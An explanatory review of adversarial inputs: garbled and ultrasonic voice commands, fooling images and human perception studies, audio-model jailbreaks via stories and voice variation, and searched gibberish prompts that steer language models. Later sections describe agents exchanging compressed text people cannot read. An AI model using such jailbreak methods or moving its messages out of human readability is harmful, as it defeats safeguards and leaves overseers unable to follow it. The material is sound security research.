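Carlini and colleagues tried a filter that deletes random parts of each recording. It relies on garbled commands being barely recognisable to the machine, so that a little more damage makes them fail. Deleting 8% of each recording cut the share of garbled sentences that Google transcribed correctly from 41.7% to 26.6% and lowered accuracy on ordinary speech by about 1%. Deleting 20% cut the share to 7.5% but lowered accuracy on ordinary speech by more than 14%, which users would probably not tolerate.

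Their most successful defence was a detector that learned to distinguish ordinary speech from garbled commands. It caught 99.8% of the garbled commands and wrongly rejected 0.2% of the ordinary ones. But every attack in its training data came from the same garbling program. When the researchers tried it on 51 commands built from Sphinx's model, it caught only 69.3%. The 99.8% rate therefore depends on attackers using a known method. Nguyen and colleagues had a similar problem when AlexNet learned to spot the style of one picture generator.

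Abdullah and colleagues call such detectors "impractical and brittle". They expect a detector to reject some genuine commands, and frustrated users to switch to another product. People with unusual speech could be at particular risk of rejection. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) concerns a Czech speaker with a speech disorder and a surgical opening in the windpipe. Eight strangers transcribed 25 of the speaker's utterances and, on average, made more errors than there were characters to transcribe. Even the best listener, a researcher who had prepared the recordings and knew roughly what to expect, had an error rate of 42%. This speaker would be unable to use a device that rejected everything strangers can't understand.

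### Later attacks and better systems

The attack on Sphinx took more than a day per command and required full access to the recogniser. Abdullah and colleagues avoided both limits by exploiting the signal processing that most recognisers share. Using four kinds of distortion, they could produce a clip in a fraction of a second and usually found one that worked within a few minutes. They tested twelve systems, seven of them commercial, and found a working clip for every phrase they tried on each. They collected about 20,000 clips that the systems accepted.

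They also played clips to seven of the systems from a loudspeaker one foot from the microphone. One system, Mozilla's DeepSpeech, transcribed all 15 of its clips correctly, and the other six transcribed 20 of 24. One of the six had rejected all the most distorted clips, so the researchers gave it milder ones. DeepSpeech learns its own features instead of using the standard ones, so replacing the standard features would not necessarily stop the attack. A common program for finding speech in recordings did not help either, because it correctly located the speech in all 36 clips the researchers gave it.

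The evidence about people is much weaker, because Abdullah and colleagues did not test any listeners. They argue that online studies can't control for things like hearing, first language and equipment, and that a small study of their own would have been anecdotal. They rely instead on established research about which sounds people find hard to understand. But they recommend that an attacker listen to the last ten or so candidates and choose the worst-sounding one, the kind of judgement that had failed with "call 911".

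Wang, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks*, repeated both methods on newer commercial systems. When they uploaded ten clips of the 2016 kind as files, the Google, Amazon and Microsoft services transcribed nine or ten of them correctly. When they played the clips from half a metre away, the Amazon Echo accepted two, Google Home and Microsoft's Cortana one each, and Siri and Samsung's Bixby none. The garbled wake phrases, such as "OK Google", always failed, which is a serious obstacle for an attacker because an assistant won't respond to other commands until it has been woken. Longer commands were easier to recognise because the systems could use the surrounding words to work out the unclear ones.

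Wang and colleagues give two reasons why the assistants did better than the transcription services. Sound loses quality as it travels through the air, and manufacturers make assistants less sensitive to noisy audio so that they don't activate by accident. This lower sensitivity also makes assistants miss genuine wake phrases. When the researchers played genuine phrases only 5 decibels louder than white noise, Google's assistant responded to 70%, Siri to 20% and Bixby to none. Ten clips per method is a small sample, and an attacker who tuned new clips to a particular assistant might do better.

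The survey also casts doubt on whether the 2016 clips were really unintelligible. They averaged 0.57 on a computed measure of intelligibility that runs from 0 to 1, and Wang and colleagues infer that people might be able to understand some of them, though they did not check this with listeners. One of the 2019 distortions scored only 0.06, which should make it the hardest for people to understand, but no system accepted those clips. Another scored 0.42, and the transcription services recognized eight to ten of its ten clips. Three scores are too few to establish a pattern.

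The attack that worked best on the assistants used ordinary speech rather than noise. It changed the rhythm and intonation so that a recogniser would transcribe a similar-sounding sentence, for example "an iPhone is coming" instead of "typhoon is coming". Google Home accepted four of ten such clips and Siri accepted three. People nearby would hear normal speech, so these are perturbed inputs. The method can only turn a sentence into one that sounds much like it, which limits the commands an attacker can give.

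### Commands that people cannot hear

People can still hear a garbled command and may wonder what the noise was. *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2017) avoided this by transmitting commands as ultrasound, which is too high for people to hear. Microphones slightly distort the signals they pick up, and this distortion can recreate the original voice at normal frequencies inside the device. The recogniser then receives something close to ordinary speech.

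Zhang and colleagues tested seven speech recognition systems on 16 types of device. Their demonstrations included starting a video call on an iPhone and changing the navigation in an Audi. The recogniser correctly transcribes what the microphone passes on. The microphone responds to the sound differently from the human ear, so making the recogniser's features more like human hearing would not remove the difference. The researchers propose changing the hardware and using software to detect traces of the conversion. In a more recent listening test (Ling, Hu and colleagues, *Sirens' Whisper*, 2026), 32 people tried to tell recordings with a hidden command from recordings without one. They were right 47.5% to 52.5% of the time across five settings, where guessing would give 50%.

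### Audio models in 2026

Current systems still produce words from noise that nobody designed to fool them. Barański and colleagues collected many stock phrases that Whisper produces this way, including "thank you". Others, such as "thanks for watching", probably come from the video subtitles in its training data. The same sound often produced different text when the researchers cut it to a different length, so the words seem to come largely from Whisper's training rather than from any resemblance to the sound.

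Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, found that Whisper large-v3 wrote text for 44% of one set of everyday sounds and 76% of a set of city sounds. They note that the same part of Whisper writes the text and estimates whether anyone is speaking. They compared its activations for noises that produced text and noises that did not, and removed the difference whenever Whisper's estimate suggested there might be no speech. This reduced the rates to 8% and 3%, but the error rate on a set of audiobook recordings rose from 4.0% to 5.3%, and Whisper rejected about 2% of the real speech as silence.

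Audio language models don't just transcribe speech but respond to it as a chatbot would, so an attacker can aim for a jailbreak instead of a fixed command. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models*, conclude that research on attacks is well ahead of research on defences, which remain limited and mostly react to known attacks. They also note that converting sound into a limited set of tokens can discard details that matter for safety, but keeping the continuous signal gives attackers more to manipulate.

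*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models with 100 harmful and 100 harmless spoken requests. Some attacks placed the harmful request inside a story or role-play. Others tried up to 20 versions of the request and counted as successful if any one worked. These versions changed either the voice (including its language, accent, emotion and speed) or the recording, such as by adding noise or echo. The study included two defences: a separate model called VoiceShield that screens incoming audio, and a written instruction telling the audio model to be careful.

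| Defence | Plain harmful request answered | Request in a story | Up to 20 voices | Up to 20 altered recordings | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 37.6% | 45.8% | 22.3% | 17.1% |
| VoiceShield | 4.4% | 16.2% | 44.1% | 18.9% | 30.7% |
| Cautionary instruction | 0.3% | 9.7% | 9.8% | 2.2% | 46.1% |

VoiceShield more than halved the success of story attacks but hardly affected attacks that varied the voice. The cautionary instruction worked much better against all the attacks, but it also made the models refuse nearly half of the harmless requests. Trying 20 voices took about 75 seconds per request, compared with 12 for a story, so Feng and colleagues consider stories the more practical threat.

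In most of these attacks, a listener who knew the language would hear a harmful request in an unusual voice and might catch what the model missed. However, Feng and colleagues did not measure how natural or noticeable the clips were. They also did not play the clips through loudspeakers or test commercial assistants, so their figures don't measure how often a phone or smart speaker now on sale would accept such a request.

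## Do people really perceive nothing in these images and sounds?

Listeners could almost never write down the noise-like commands built for Sphinx, but they may still have heard something in them. Lepori and Firestone argue that free description is a poor test of perception because people often know more than they can report. Someone who can't say what path a ball will take when it comes off a swinging string may still put a cup in the right place to catch it. Some patients with damage to the visual part of the brain can't describe the angle of a line, but answer correctly when asked whether it is horizontal or vertical.

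People also have to decide what is worth reporting. A listener who hears mostly noise and perhaps the words "nine one one" might write those words down or leave the answer blank. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* similarly argues that when people are compared with machines, a failure may come from the test conditions rather than a missing ability.

### Forced choice, sensitivity and criterion

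In a forced-choice experiment, participants must pick one of a fixed set of answers, even if they feel they are guessing. With two answers, people who perceive nothing useful will be right about half the time. If a group is reliably right more often than that, at least some of its members must have perceived something useful.

Psychologists distinguish between sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell two things apart, and criterion, which is how readily the person says "odd". Suppose one reviewer flags 50% of forged documents and 16% of genuine ones, while another flags 84% of the forgeries and 50% of the genuine ones. The second reviewer catches more forgeries, but only by being more suspicious of everything. The usual measure of sensitivity, *d*′, is the same for both:

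*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*H* is the share of odd inputs that the person flags, and *F* is the share of ordinary inputs they flag by mistake. The function *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so *z*(50%) = 0, *z*(84%) ≈ 1 and *z*(16%) ≈ −1. Both reviewers therefore have a *d*′ of about 1, and someone who can't tell odd inputs from ordinary ones has a *d*′ of 0. When people choose between two items presented together, they can compare them directly, and the formula becomes *d*′ = √2 × *z*(*P*), where *P* is the share of correct choices.

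Free transcription mixes up the two, because a listener may leave a blank through low sensitivity or through caution.

### Guessing what the machine saw

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, applied forced choice to pictures. They told participants that a machine had labelled some pictures and sometimes gave surprising answers. In the first experiment, 200 people saw 48 of the patterned pictures that Nguyen and colleagues had bred, each with the machine's label and a label taken at random from another picture. Participants chose the machine's label 74% of the time, and 98% of them chose it more often than guessing would predict. They tended to prefer the machine's label for 45 of the 48 pictures.

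Seven more experiments varied the pictures and the choices. The table also includes the average agreement in each experiment. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers later calculated these averages from the same data for their paper *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020).

| Pictures and task | Participants above chance | Pictures above chance | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
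| Patterned pictures: machine's label or a random one | 98% | 94% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterned pictures: machine's first or second choice | 91% | 71% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterned pictures: guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 79% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterned pictures: "What is this?", with 48 labels | 90% | 81% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static: match a label to one of eight pictures | 81% | 100% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
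| Altered handwritten digits: which digit did the machine see? | 89% | 73% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch in one corner | 87% | 100% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Computer-drawn objects with an altered surface | 83% | 78% | 59.6% | 50% |

The second experiment tested whether people were relying on a simple cue such as colour by having them choose between the machine's first and second choices. Colour could lead someone to pick "bagel" over "pinwheel" for an orange-yellow blob, but it wouldn't help them choose between "bagel" and "pretzel", the machine's top two labels. Agreement with the machine fell but stayed above chance. Asking people to label the pictures themselves, instead of guessing what a machine had said, made almost no difference.

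The result for static is the most surprising. Participants saw all eight pictures at once, along with a label such as "robin" and five real photographs of robins, and picked the picture that matched best. They chose the picture the machine had given that label 29% of the time, and they did better than chance on every picture. Zhou and Firestone note that people who look very closely at these pictures may see a small object, often near the centre. Participants did better on later trials, perhaps because they were learning what to look for. But the same eight pictures stayed on the screen throughout, so they could also have improved by ruling out pictures they had already used.

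These results don't show that people mistook the pictures for photographs of robins or bagels. Zhou and Firestone think most participants probably wouldn't have recognised the objects without labels to choose from. They compare the pictures to a cloud that looks like a dog without appearing to be one. An image classifier with a fixed list of labels can't express that distinction, and neither could the participants, who also had to choose from given labels.

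### How much agreement is that?

Dujmović and colleagues objected that the percentages of participants and pictures above chance make the agreement look much stronger than it was. In the experiments with 48 labels, a person who guessed would match the machine on one picture on average. Anyone who matched it on two therefore counted as agreeing with it, just like someone who matched it on all 48. Half of the people with exactly one match also counted, so 45% of blindfolded participants would count as agreeing with the machine. None of the 335 participants in those two experiments matched it on half or more of the pictures.

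*An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* (2019) used a stricter count for the first experiment, including people and pictures only if their results were further above 50% than guessing would be likely to produce. This lowered the share of participants from 98% to 81.2% and the share of pictures from 94% to 85.4%. Both are still large majorities, and guessing would produce only a few percent on this measure.

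People's agreement with the machine also varied greatly between pictures. One picture labelled "chainlink fence" looks like a chainlink fence. Others show a feature that the labelled object shares with many other objects, such as the repeated rectangles of a keyboard. With 48 labels to choose from, agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 pictures. For about three quarters of the pictures, the label people chose most often was not the machine's.

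Dujmović and colleagues concluded that people were making educated guesses from simple features, and tested this by changing the wrong answers people could choose from. One picture contains a glowing orange curve that a network labels "volcano" with more than 99% confidence. When the alternatives were three random labels, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time across ten such pictures, compared with 25% for guessing. When the alternatives also fitted the picture (for the orange curve, "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp"), agreement fell to 28.5%. All of these labels were available to the network when it made its confident choices.

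The choice of images mattered as much. A separate group of people chose the most and least convincing of five fooling images for each of ten categories. New participants agreed with the network far more often than chance on the most convincing images and less often than chance on the least convincing, though the network was equally confident about both. In another experiment, the researchers used gradient ascent to make new images of static that a network labelled with more than 99% confidence, then asked people which of three images matched a label. People did no better than guessing overall, and they didn't reliably beat chance on any single image.

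Firestone reviewed the paper by Dujmović and colleagues, and *eLife* published the exchange. His main reply was that the original study was designed to test Nguyen and colleagues' claim that their pictures were "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". Similarly, if 95% of the people on a diet lose some weight, the diet may not work very well, but it is not totally ineffective. Firestone added that Nguyen had since agreed that the phrase might have been an overstatement. He also pointed out that the critics had picked the competing labels because they fitted the pictures well, so it was no surprise that other people agreed.

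The critics accepted that their results fit this modest conclusion. But they noted that the original paper had also called the agreement "surprisingly universal" and suggested that the pictures share core visual features with the objects people and machines see in them. Those stronger claims do not hold up well. People did get something from the published fooling images, but it was mostly a colour or a shape that could belong to many things.

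Firestone accepted that people did no better than chance on the new static, and suggested that the network may have responded to details too fine for human eyes. Dujmović and colleagues doubt that eyesight explains the difference in general, since networks also make mistakes when someone changes an object's colour or turns it to an unusual angle, and people can easily see those changes. Psychologists care whether the limit lies in the eye or in how the brain recognises objects, but the distinction matters less for oversight, because a reviewer can't use a detail that is too fine to see.

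In their "knowable noise" conjecture, Zhou and Firestone had also proposed that people will tend to see a resemblance between an attack's pictures and the intended object if the attack makes visible changes, works on many networks and under varied conditions, and fools a system that normally recognises things as well as people do. Dujmović and colleagues tested 20 pictures that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. People agreed with the networks well above chance when the other labels were random, but slightly below chance when the other labels fitted the pictures. The below-chance result is partly due to the study's design, because the researchers used other people's suggestions to help choose the fitting labels and had removed any pictures that plainly showed the object. Whether people see a resemblance therefore depends a great deal on the other labels they are offered.

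### What listeners hear in garbled speech

Lepori and Firestone ran five experiments with commands built from Sphinx's own model, the kind that had been hardest to understand. They left out the adjustments for loudspeakers to make the clips as difficult as possible, and used familiar phrases such as "laughter is the best medicine". About 100 people took part in each experiment, and roughly three quarters of them passed checks on their attention and equipment. The researchers told participants that a robot had hidden English messages in about half of the clips.

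In the first experiment, participants heard a clip and the same clip played backwards, and chose the one that contained English. Reversing a clip preserves its length, loudness and mix of frequencies but destroys the patterns of speech. They were right 70.6% of the time. In the second experiment, participants heard one clip at a time and said whether it was speech. They called 63.0% of the forward clips speech, but also 38.5% of the backward ones, so they were right 62.2% of the time overall.

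These results give the following sensitivities:

Two clips: *d*′ = √2 × *z*(0.706) ≈ 0.77

One clip: *d*′ = *z*(0.630) − *z*(0.385) ≈ 0.62

Both are well above zero, but weak. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, a listener with a *d*′ of 0.62 who caught 90% of the hidden messages would also flag about three quarters of the backward clips, and one who flagged only 5% of the backward clips would catch about 15% of the messages. The estimate of 0.62 may also be too high. When the researchers repeated that experiment, people were right only 63.8% of the time, which gives a *d*′ of about 0.50.

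The listeners' criterion was almost exactly neutral, since they missed speech about as often as they reported speech that wasn't there. This is probably because they knew that about half the clips contained speech. Carlini's listeners had no such hint when they heard a clip between two spoken phrases, and most didn't try to transcribe it. Some of the gap between the two studies may therefore come from how willing people were to report speech, as well as from how hard the tasks were.

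The other three experiments tested whether people understood any of the words. In each, participants chose between two answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

- In the third, people heard a phrase without its last word, such as "It is no use crying over spilled", and chose between "milk" and a word from another phrase. They were right 67.6% of the time. The 20 phrases were those that listeners in the second experiment had found easiest to identify as speech, so the result may not apply to harder ones.
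- The fourth was the same except that the two words appeared only after the clip had finished, so that they could not influence what people heard the first time. Accuracy was 67.8%, and 69.8% on trials where people played the clip only once.
- In the fifth, people heard a sum such as "six minus two" and chose the answer. They were right 64.6% of the time.

The sums are the best evidence of understanding, because a single misheard word can change the answer. If listeners either understood a sum completely or guessed, a score of 64.6% would mean they understood about 29% of the sums. They could also have got some right by hearing only "minus" and choosing the smaller answer, but Lepori and Firestone found that people were still right 67.8% of the time on sums where this strategy would fail. However, someone who heard both numbers but missed the word between them could often have worked out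 which answer was possible.

Lepori and Firestone were a little more cautious in the version they published in 2022 than in their first draft, writing that people "can sometimes" show understanding of such clips. Forced choice doesn't always uncover hidden understanding. The people who sorted late-stage model metamers into categories, and those who listened for hidden commands in *Sirens' Whisper*, also chose from fixed answers and did little or no better than guessing.

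### Small changes can sway people too

Fooling images and garbled commands look or sound odd, which gives people a reason to search them for meaning, while perturbed pictures still look like ordinary photographs. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) investigated whether the changes that mislead networks also affect people.

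"Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans" describes an experiment in which researchers altered photographs to fool ten networks at once. They had given each network an extra first step that blurred the picture much as the eye does. The changes were noticeable, but an unhurried viewer could still recognise the animal or vegetable. The 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flickering patterns that cut short further processing, and then chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog".

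People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals. Poorer picture quality alone could have caused this, so the researchers also tested versions in which they flipped each change upside down before adding it to the picture. This kept the amount of distortion the same but had almost no effect on networks. People made fewer mistakes with the flipped changes, though the difference was clear only for pets and vegetables and was marginal for spiders and snakes. In another test, participants had to choose between two wrong labels. For example, they had to call an aeroplane a cat or a dog after it had been altered towards "dog". They chose the label that the change was meant to produce significantly more than half the time.

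Elsayed and colleagues say that the pictures generally did not fool people who had unlimited time. Five years later, many of the same researchers found a way to measure a smaller effect without limiting viewing time. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues showed people two altered versions of the same photograph. For example, one version of an omelette might be altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and participants had to say which omelette looked more like a cat. Each of the three main experiments had nearly 400 participants.

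Since neither picture looks anything like a cat, people unaffected by the changes would choose each one half the time. Participants instead favoured the picture that networks scored as more cat-like, and the effect grew with the size of the change. When the question was about trucks, their choices shifted towards the other picture, so they were not just choosing the clearer or the more distorted of the two.

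The effect was reliable even when no pixel changed by more than 2 levels on a scale from 0 to 255, but it was tiny. With changes that small, people chose the expected picture 52% of the time in the omelette type of experiment, compared with 85.3% for a network that had played no part in making the pictures. Sensitivity (*d*′) was about 0.07 for people and 1.48 for the network. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants usually felt their choices were arbitrary. They could not have warned anyone about the change, although it had affected their answers.

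Veerabadran and colleagues also repeated a version of the earlier cat-and-dog test without a time limit. People made errors on 13.5% of the altered pictures and 8.9% of those with the change turned upside down. The researchers acknowledge that part of the effect in brief viewing may therefore come from changes that cover up details people need. The experiments with pairs of pictures avoid this problem because both versions come from the same photograph and neither answer conflicts with what it shows.

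They say someone might use such changes to influence people on a large scale, for example by making a politician's photograph seem more trustworthy. They tested only categories such as cats, chairs and clocks, so there is no evidence yet that this would work.

### What people report depends on how they are asked

A reviewer normally sees one input at a time, with no list of possible answers and no warning that half of the inputs are fake. Each of these conditions affects what the reviewer is likely to report.

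The wording of the question matters most for fooling images. Someone shown an orange curve with the label "volcano" may well agree that it looks like one, but might have agreed just as readily to "table lamp". So when a reviewer finds the model's label plausible, that is weak evidence that the model was right to accept the picture. Asking whether the picture is a photograph of a volcano would be more useful. None of the forced-choice experiments on fooling images offered "none of these" as an answer, so they don't show how many people would have accepted the pictures as genuine.

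Knowing what to expect can help or mislead. If a driver suspects that someone has tampered with a speed limit sign, the car might have read only a few other numbers, and Zhou and Firestone suggest that people could use a short list of possibilities like this to work out the machine's mistake. But Carlini's team knew what their garbled "call 911" said and still wrongly judged that strangers would not understand it. A general warning that some inputs are fake may also lead reviewers to flag more inputs, both fake and genuine, without making them any better at telling the two apart.

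Comparison gives people more information. The listeners with a *d*′ of 0.62 for single clips should in theory be right about 67% of the time when they can compare two, up from 62%. This expected gain accounts for much of the improvement Lepori and Firestone found. Comparison is even more important for perturbed pictures, since the smallest changes affected people's choices only slightly even with two versions side by side. An organisation that keeps the original of a photograph or document can let its reviewers compare the two versions, or have software check the files for differences, but a picture of static or a burst of noise from a stranger has no original.

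## Why do language models follow text that people cannot read, and can a filter catch it?

A language model can also accept text that looks to a person like a printing error. Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, gave this prompt to Vicuna-7B, a small open chatbot:

`locale plaprep(',/),Pluginlla Steophib family.\ Connect sigu describootbetween genus Pororno`

Vicuna's output was "Porrorchis is a genus of worms belonging to the family Plagiorhynchidae," followed by the claim that these worms are commonly known as "stophibian". That name apparently came from "Steophib" in the prompt.

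### Building a prompt from its answer

Cherepanova and Zou first chose the sentence about worms, which comes from Wikipedia, and then searched for a prompt that would make the model produce it. They used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a search program that other researchers had developed to produce jailbreaks. The program started from a row of exclamation marks. In each of 1,000 rounds, it used the model's internals to estimate which replacement tokens would make the sentence more likely, tested 256 replacements and kept the best. Like the program that bred fooling images, it judged candidates only by the model's response, so nothing pushed the prompt towards readable English.

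The search often failed. Vicuna-7B reproduced 66% of the chosen Wikipedia sentences exactly, 40% of the news headlines and 35% of the sentences from company emails. LLaMA2-7B, another small chatbot, reproduced between 20% and 40%. Short sentences were much easier to obtain than long ones.

The two models reproduced 81% and 55% of the harmful sentences, even though safety training should have made these harder to obtain. Cherepanova and Zou suspect that safety training does not carry over well to text so unlike ordinary language. Predictability may also matter, since collections with more predictable sentences were generally easier to reproduce.

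These prompts are fragile. Fewer than 20% still worked after the researchers removed a single token, and fewer than 3% worked after they removed the punctuation. The worm prompt shows that a search can find a string that triggers one particular sentence, but this fragility makes it poor evidence that Vicuna reads some private language.

### Evil twins

In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) set the harder goal of finding an unreadable prompt that would make a model behave as it does for a given readable prompt, across the whole range of answers it might give. They called such a prompt an evil twin.

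Take the readable prompt *p**, "Describe the star formation process." The researchers first collected 100 of the model's answers to it, *d*₁ to *d*₁₀₀. They then searched all strings of tokens for the prompt *p* that makes those same answers most likely:

*p* = argmax Σᵢ log *P*(*d*ᵢ | *p*)

Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. They normally use it to find the settings of a model that best explain some data, but here the model stays fixed and the unknown is the prompt. The formula follows from a standard measure of how much two prompts differ in their effects, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

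KL = average of [log *P*(*d* | *p**) − log *P*(*d* | *p*)]

The average is over the model's answers to the original prompt, and a value of 0 means that the two prompts have identical effects. Only the second term depends on *p*, so the search reduces the divergence by raising that term.

For the star prompt, the search found "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect", with a divergence of 4.4. Melamed and colleagues also showed GPT-4 the answers and asked it to guess the prompt. Its guess, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", had a divergence of 16.3. This means a typical answer to the original prompt was about 80 times less likely after the gibberish than after the original prompt itself, and about 12 million times less likely after GPT-4's question. Small differences at each token multiply over a long answer, and the measure counts differences in style and length as well as content.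 Across 100 prompts, a search that started from GPT-4's guess ended closer to the original than the guess itself 92% of the time.

The number of possible strings helps explain why the highest-scoring ones are unreadable. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens, and only a minute fraction of them are sentences. If the score doesn't reward readability, the best string will almost certainly be one that nobody would write.

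Twins found on one model often worked on others. The researchers gave 100 of Vicuna's twins to other chatbots and had GPT-4 grade the answers against the original prompts. Google's Gemini Pro earned the top grade for 75 twins, GPT-4 for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku for 36. Late-stage metamers from standard image networks rarely worked on other networks. One reason for the difference may be that many twins still contain recognisable pieces. The twin of "Name two ways to aerate soil" was "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", where "két" is Hungarian for "two". A person could guess the subject of that prompt, though not necessarily the whole request.

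### Strings that models can translate back

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, selected strings for their meaning rather than for the answers they produce. They began by shuffling the words of a sentence *S* and inserting exclamation marks. A program then proposed single-token replacements and kept whichever version *x* made it easiest for two small models to reconstruct the original:

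*S*′ = argmax Σ_M Σ_t log *P*_M(*S* | *x*, *t*)

Here *M* stands for each model and *t* for each version of the reconstruction task, such as a request to translate the string into natural language. In one example sentence, Carly had collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and a seastar with 14 arms. The unreadable version of that sentence began "lEach and: algebra dinner! absolutely 7 do): shortly. seastar collectedthe".

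The researchers then asked ordinary questions about such strings. One set of 100 texts gave facts about invented companies and people, which no model could have known from training. Another set was 100 fairly easy maths problems. The table shows the accuracy of five models that played no part in the search, and of one of them, GPT-4o, separately.

| Text given to the model | Facts, five models | Facts, GPT-4o | Maths, five models | Maths, GPT-4o |
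|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 98% | 88% | 95% |
| Shuffled, with exclamation marks | 54% | 61% | 27% | 25% |
| Selected unreadable string | 80% | 88% | 54% | 53% |

The models answered over half of the factual questions from shuffled words alone, so many of these questions required little more than picking out a name. The maths problems are a better test because the model has to match each number to what it describes. Selection doubled accuracy on the maths problems, but the models still did much worse than with readable text.

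Duan and colleagues also deleted the least influential 30% of tokens from the original problems, and the four models they tested then solved only 12% to 25% of them. This comparison is weaker than it seems, because in the example they print, the deletion removed the number 14, without which nobody could solve the problem.

The selected strings keep much of the original wording. Duan and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that the search did significantly worse when they excluded the original tokens. They tested only models, so it is unclear how much a patient person could work out. The forced-choice experiments on garbled speech suggest that a person might work out at least some of it.

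They also trained models on unreadable instructions. They took 1,000 instructions with carefully written answers, had GPT-4 shorten the instructions, and replaced each one with an unreadable version, but kept the answers unchanged. They then gave three models trained this way ordinary requests and compared the responses with those of the same models trained on the readable instructions. A judge model preferred the responses from the models trained on unreadable instructions 49.71% of the time on average, where 50% would be a tie.

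Much of what the models learned probably came from the readable answers. On a second benchmark, Llama-3-70B scored 76.0% after training on readable instructions, 74.8% after unreadable ones and 63.1% after blank ones. This is good evidence that the largest model learned something from the unreadable instructions. For the two smaller models, blank instructions lowered scores by only 2 to 4 points, so unreadable ones could add little.

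### Filtered noise or a separate pathway?

Duan and colleagues conclude that models filter out the noise in these strings and infer how the remaining words fit together. To test the first claim, they removed one token at a time and measured how far the model's final activations moved. Removing tokens from the original sentence tended to move them further than removing the added ones. To test the second, they compared the activations for an unreadable text with those for its original as the model processed the question that followed. The activations became more alike, especially at words related to the text, so the question seems to help the model sort out the scrambled words.

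Evil twins fit this account less well. If most of their strange tokens were noise, losing one should hardly change the model's answers. Melamed and colleagues replaced individual tokens with a placeholder for "unknown" and found that this generally changed the answers more for the twins than for the readable prompts. The worm prompt and others like it also tended to fail when they lost one token.

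The difference may come from how the researchers made the strings. Duan's search started from the original words and kept versions that let a model recover the sentence. The searches for twins and for fixed answers adjusted every token to change the probability of particular outputs, and a token can do that without meaning anything to a reader.

Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, found signs that some nonsense prompts work through a distinct internal pathway. They studied two small language models from the OPT family on simple factual tasks, such as naming the continent a place belongs to. A prompt found by a search program, "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough", worked better after the place name than "belongs to the continent of". Across all the tasks, the larger model answered correctly 46.1% of the time with prompts found this way and 28.8% with human-written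 ones.

The researchers then recorded which of the network's internal units became active. Prompts of the same type had an average overlap of 33 to 66 on a scale from 0 to 100, while the overlap between human-written and machine-made types was never above 26. A simple classifier could identify a prompt's type from the activations at any layer. In the smaller model, many of the units typical of machine-made prompts responded most strongly to code fragments and punctuation. Unlike model metamers, which match the activations of a natural input, the machine-made prompts produced correct answers through quite different activations.

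Training must have created the pathway, because the same search almost always failed on networks with random settings. Kervadec and colleagues suggest that it arose by accident, but they say they don't know why it leads to the right answers. The types overlapped more in their larger model than in their smaller one, and even the larger one has only 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The separation may therefore be weaker in today's much larger chatbots.

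### Shorthand for other models

Some unreadable text has a more ordinary explanation. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked leading models to compress documents for another model to read. They allowed any mixture of languages, mathematical symbols and emoji, and told the models to disregard human readers. They call the compressed text BabelTele. In their headline result, it preserved 99.5% of the meaning, as measured by questions about the text, at 27.9% of the original length.

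Paid university students answered questions about ten passages less accurately when they read the compressed BabelTele versions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro remained highly accurate. This comparison is useful because most studies of unreadable prompts rely on the researchers' own judgement of what people can read. But BabelTele mixes many languages, so a student who doesn't know Japanese or German is at a disadvantage that has little to do with how machines process text.

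How well the compression works depends on which model does it. When GPT-5.4 compressed the documents, six models from different companies answered 89% to 94% of the questions correctly, compared with 93% to 97% for the originals. When Kimi, a Chinese model, compressed them, the same six scored only 69% to 77%. Models also often wrote more reasoning before answering from the compressed versions.

Zhu and colleagues had pairs of AI agents exchange messages in this form, which cut the number of tokens by 39% to 44% while keeping at least 96.6% of the original score. Companies that pay by the token therefore have a reason to allow such messages, even if their models' own reasoning is readable. Kervadec and colleagues had already noted in 2023 that models might communicate more efficiently in unnatural language, but that developers would have to prevent it wherever people need to follow the exchange.

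### When the text also has to convince people

A spammer can't send gibberish, because the message has to get past a filter and then persuade a person. Attackers in this position make perturbed inputs instead, usually by swapping a few words for others that a classifier treats differently. Most studies of these attacks tested them on fewer than ten people or on none.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, recruited 378 people to judge more than 3,000 film, restaurant and other reviews of up to 50 words. Nine attack programs had altered some of the reviews to make a classifier mistake positive ones for negative or the reverse. Participants knew that a program might have replaced some of the words. In the first part of the study, each person saw five altered and five original reviews in random order.

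| | Original reviews | Altered reviews |
|---|---|---|
| People gave the correct label, positive or negative | 88.78% | 71.86% |
| People judged the text to be computer-altered | 21.43% | 60.33% |

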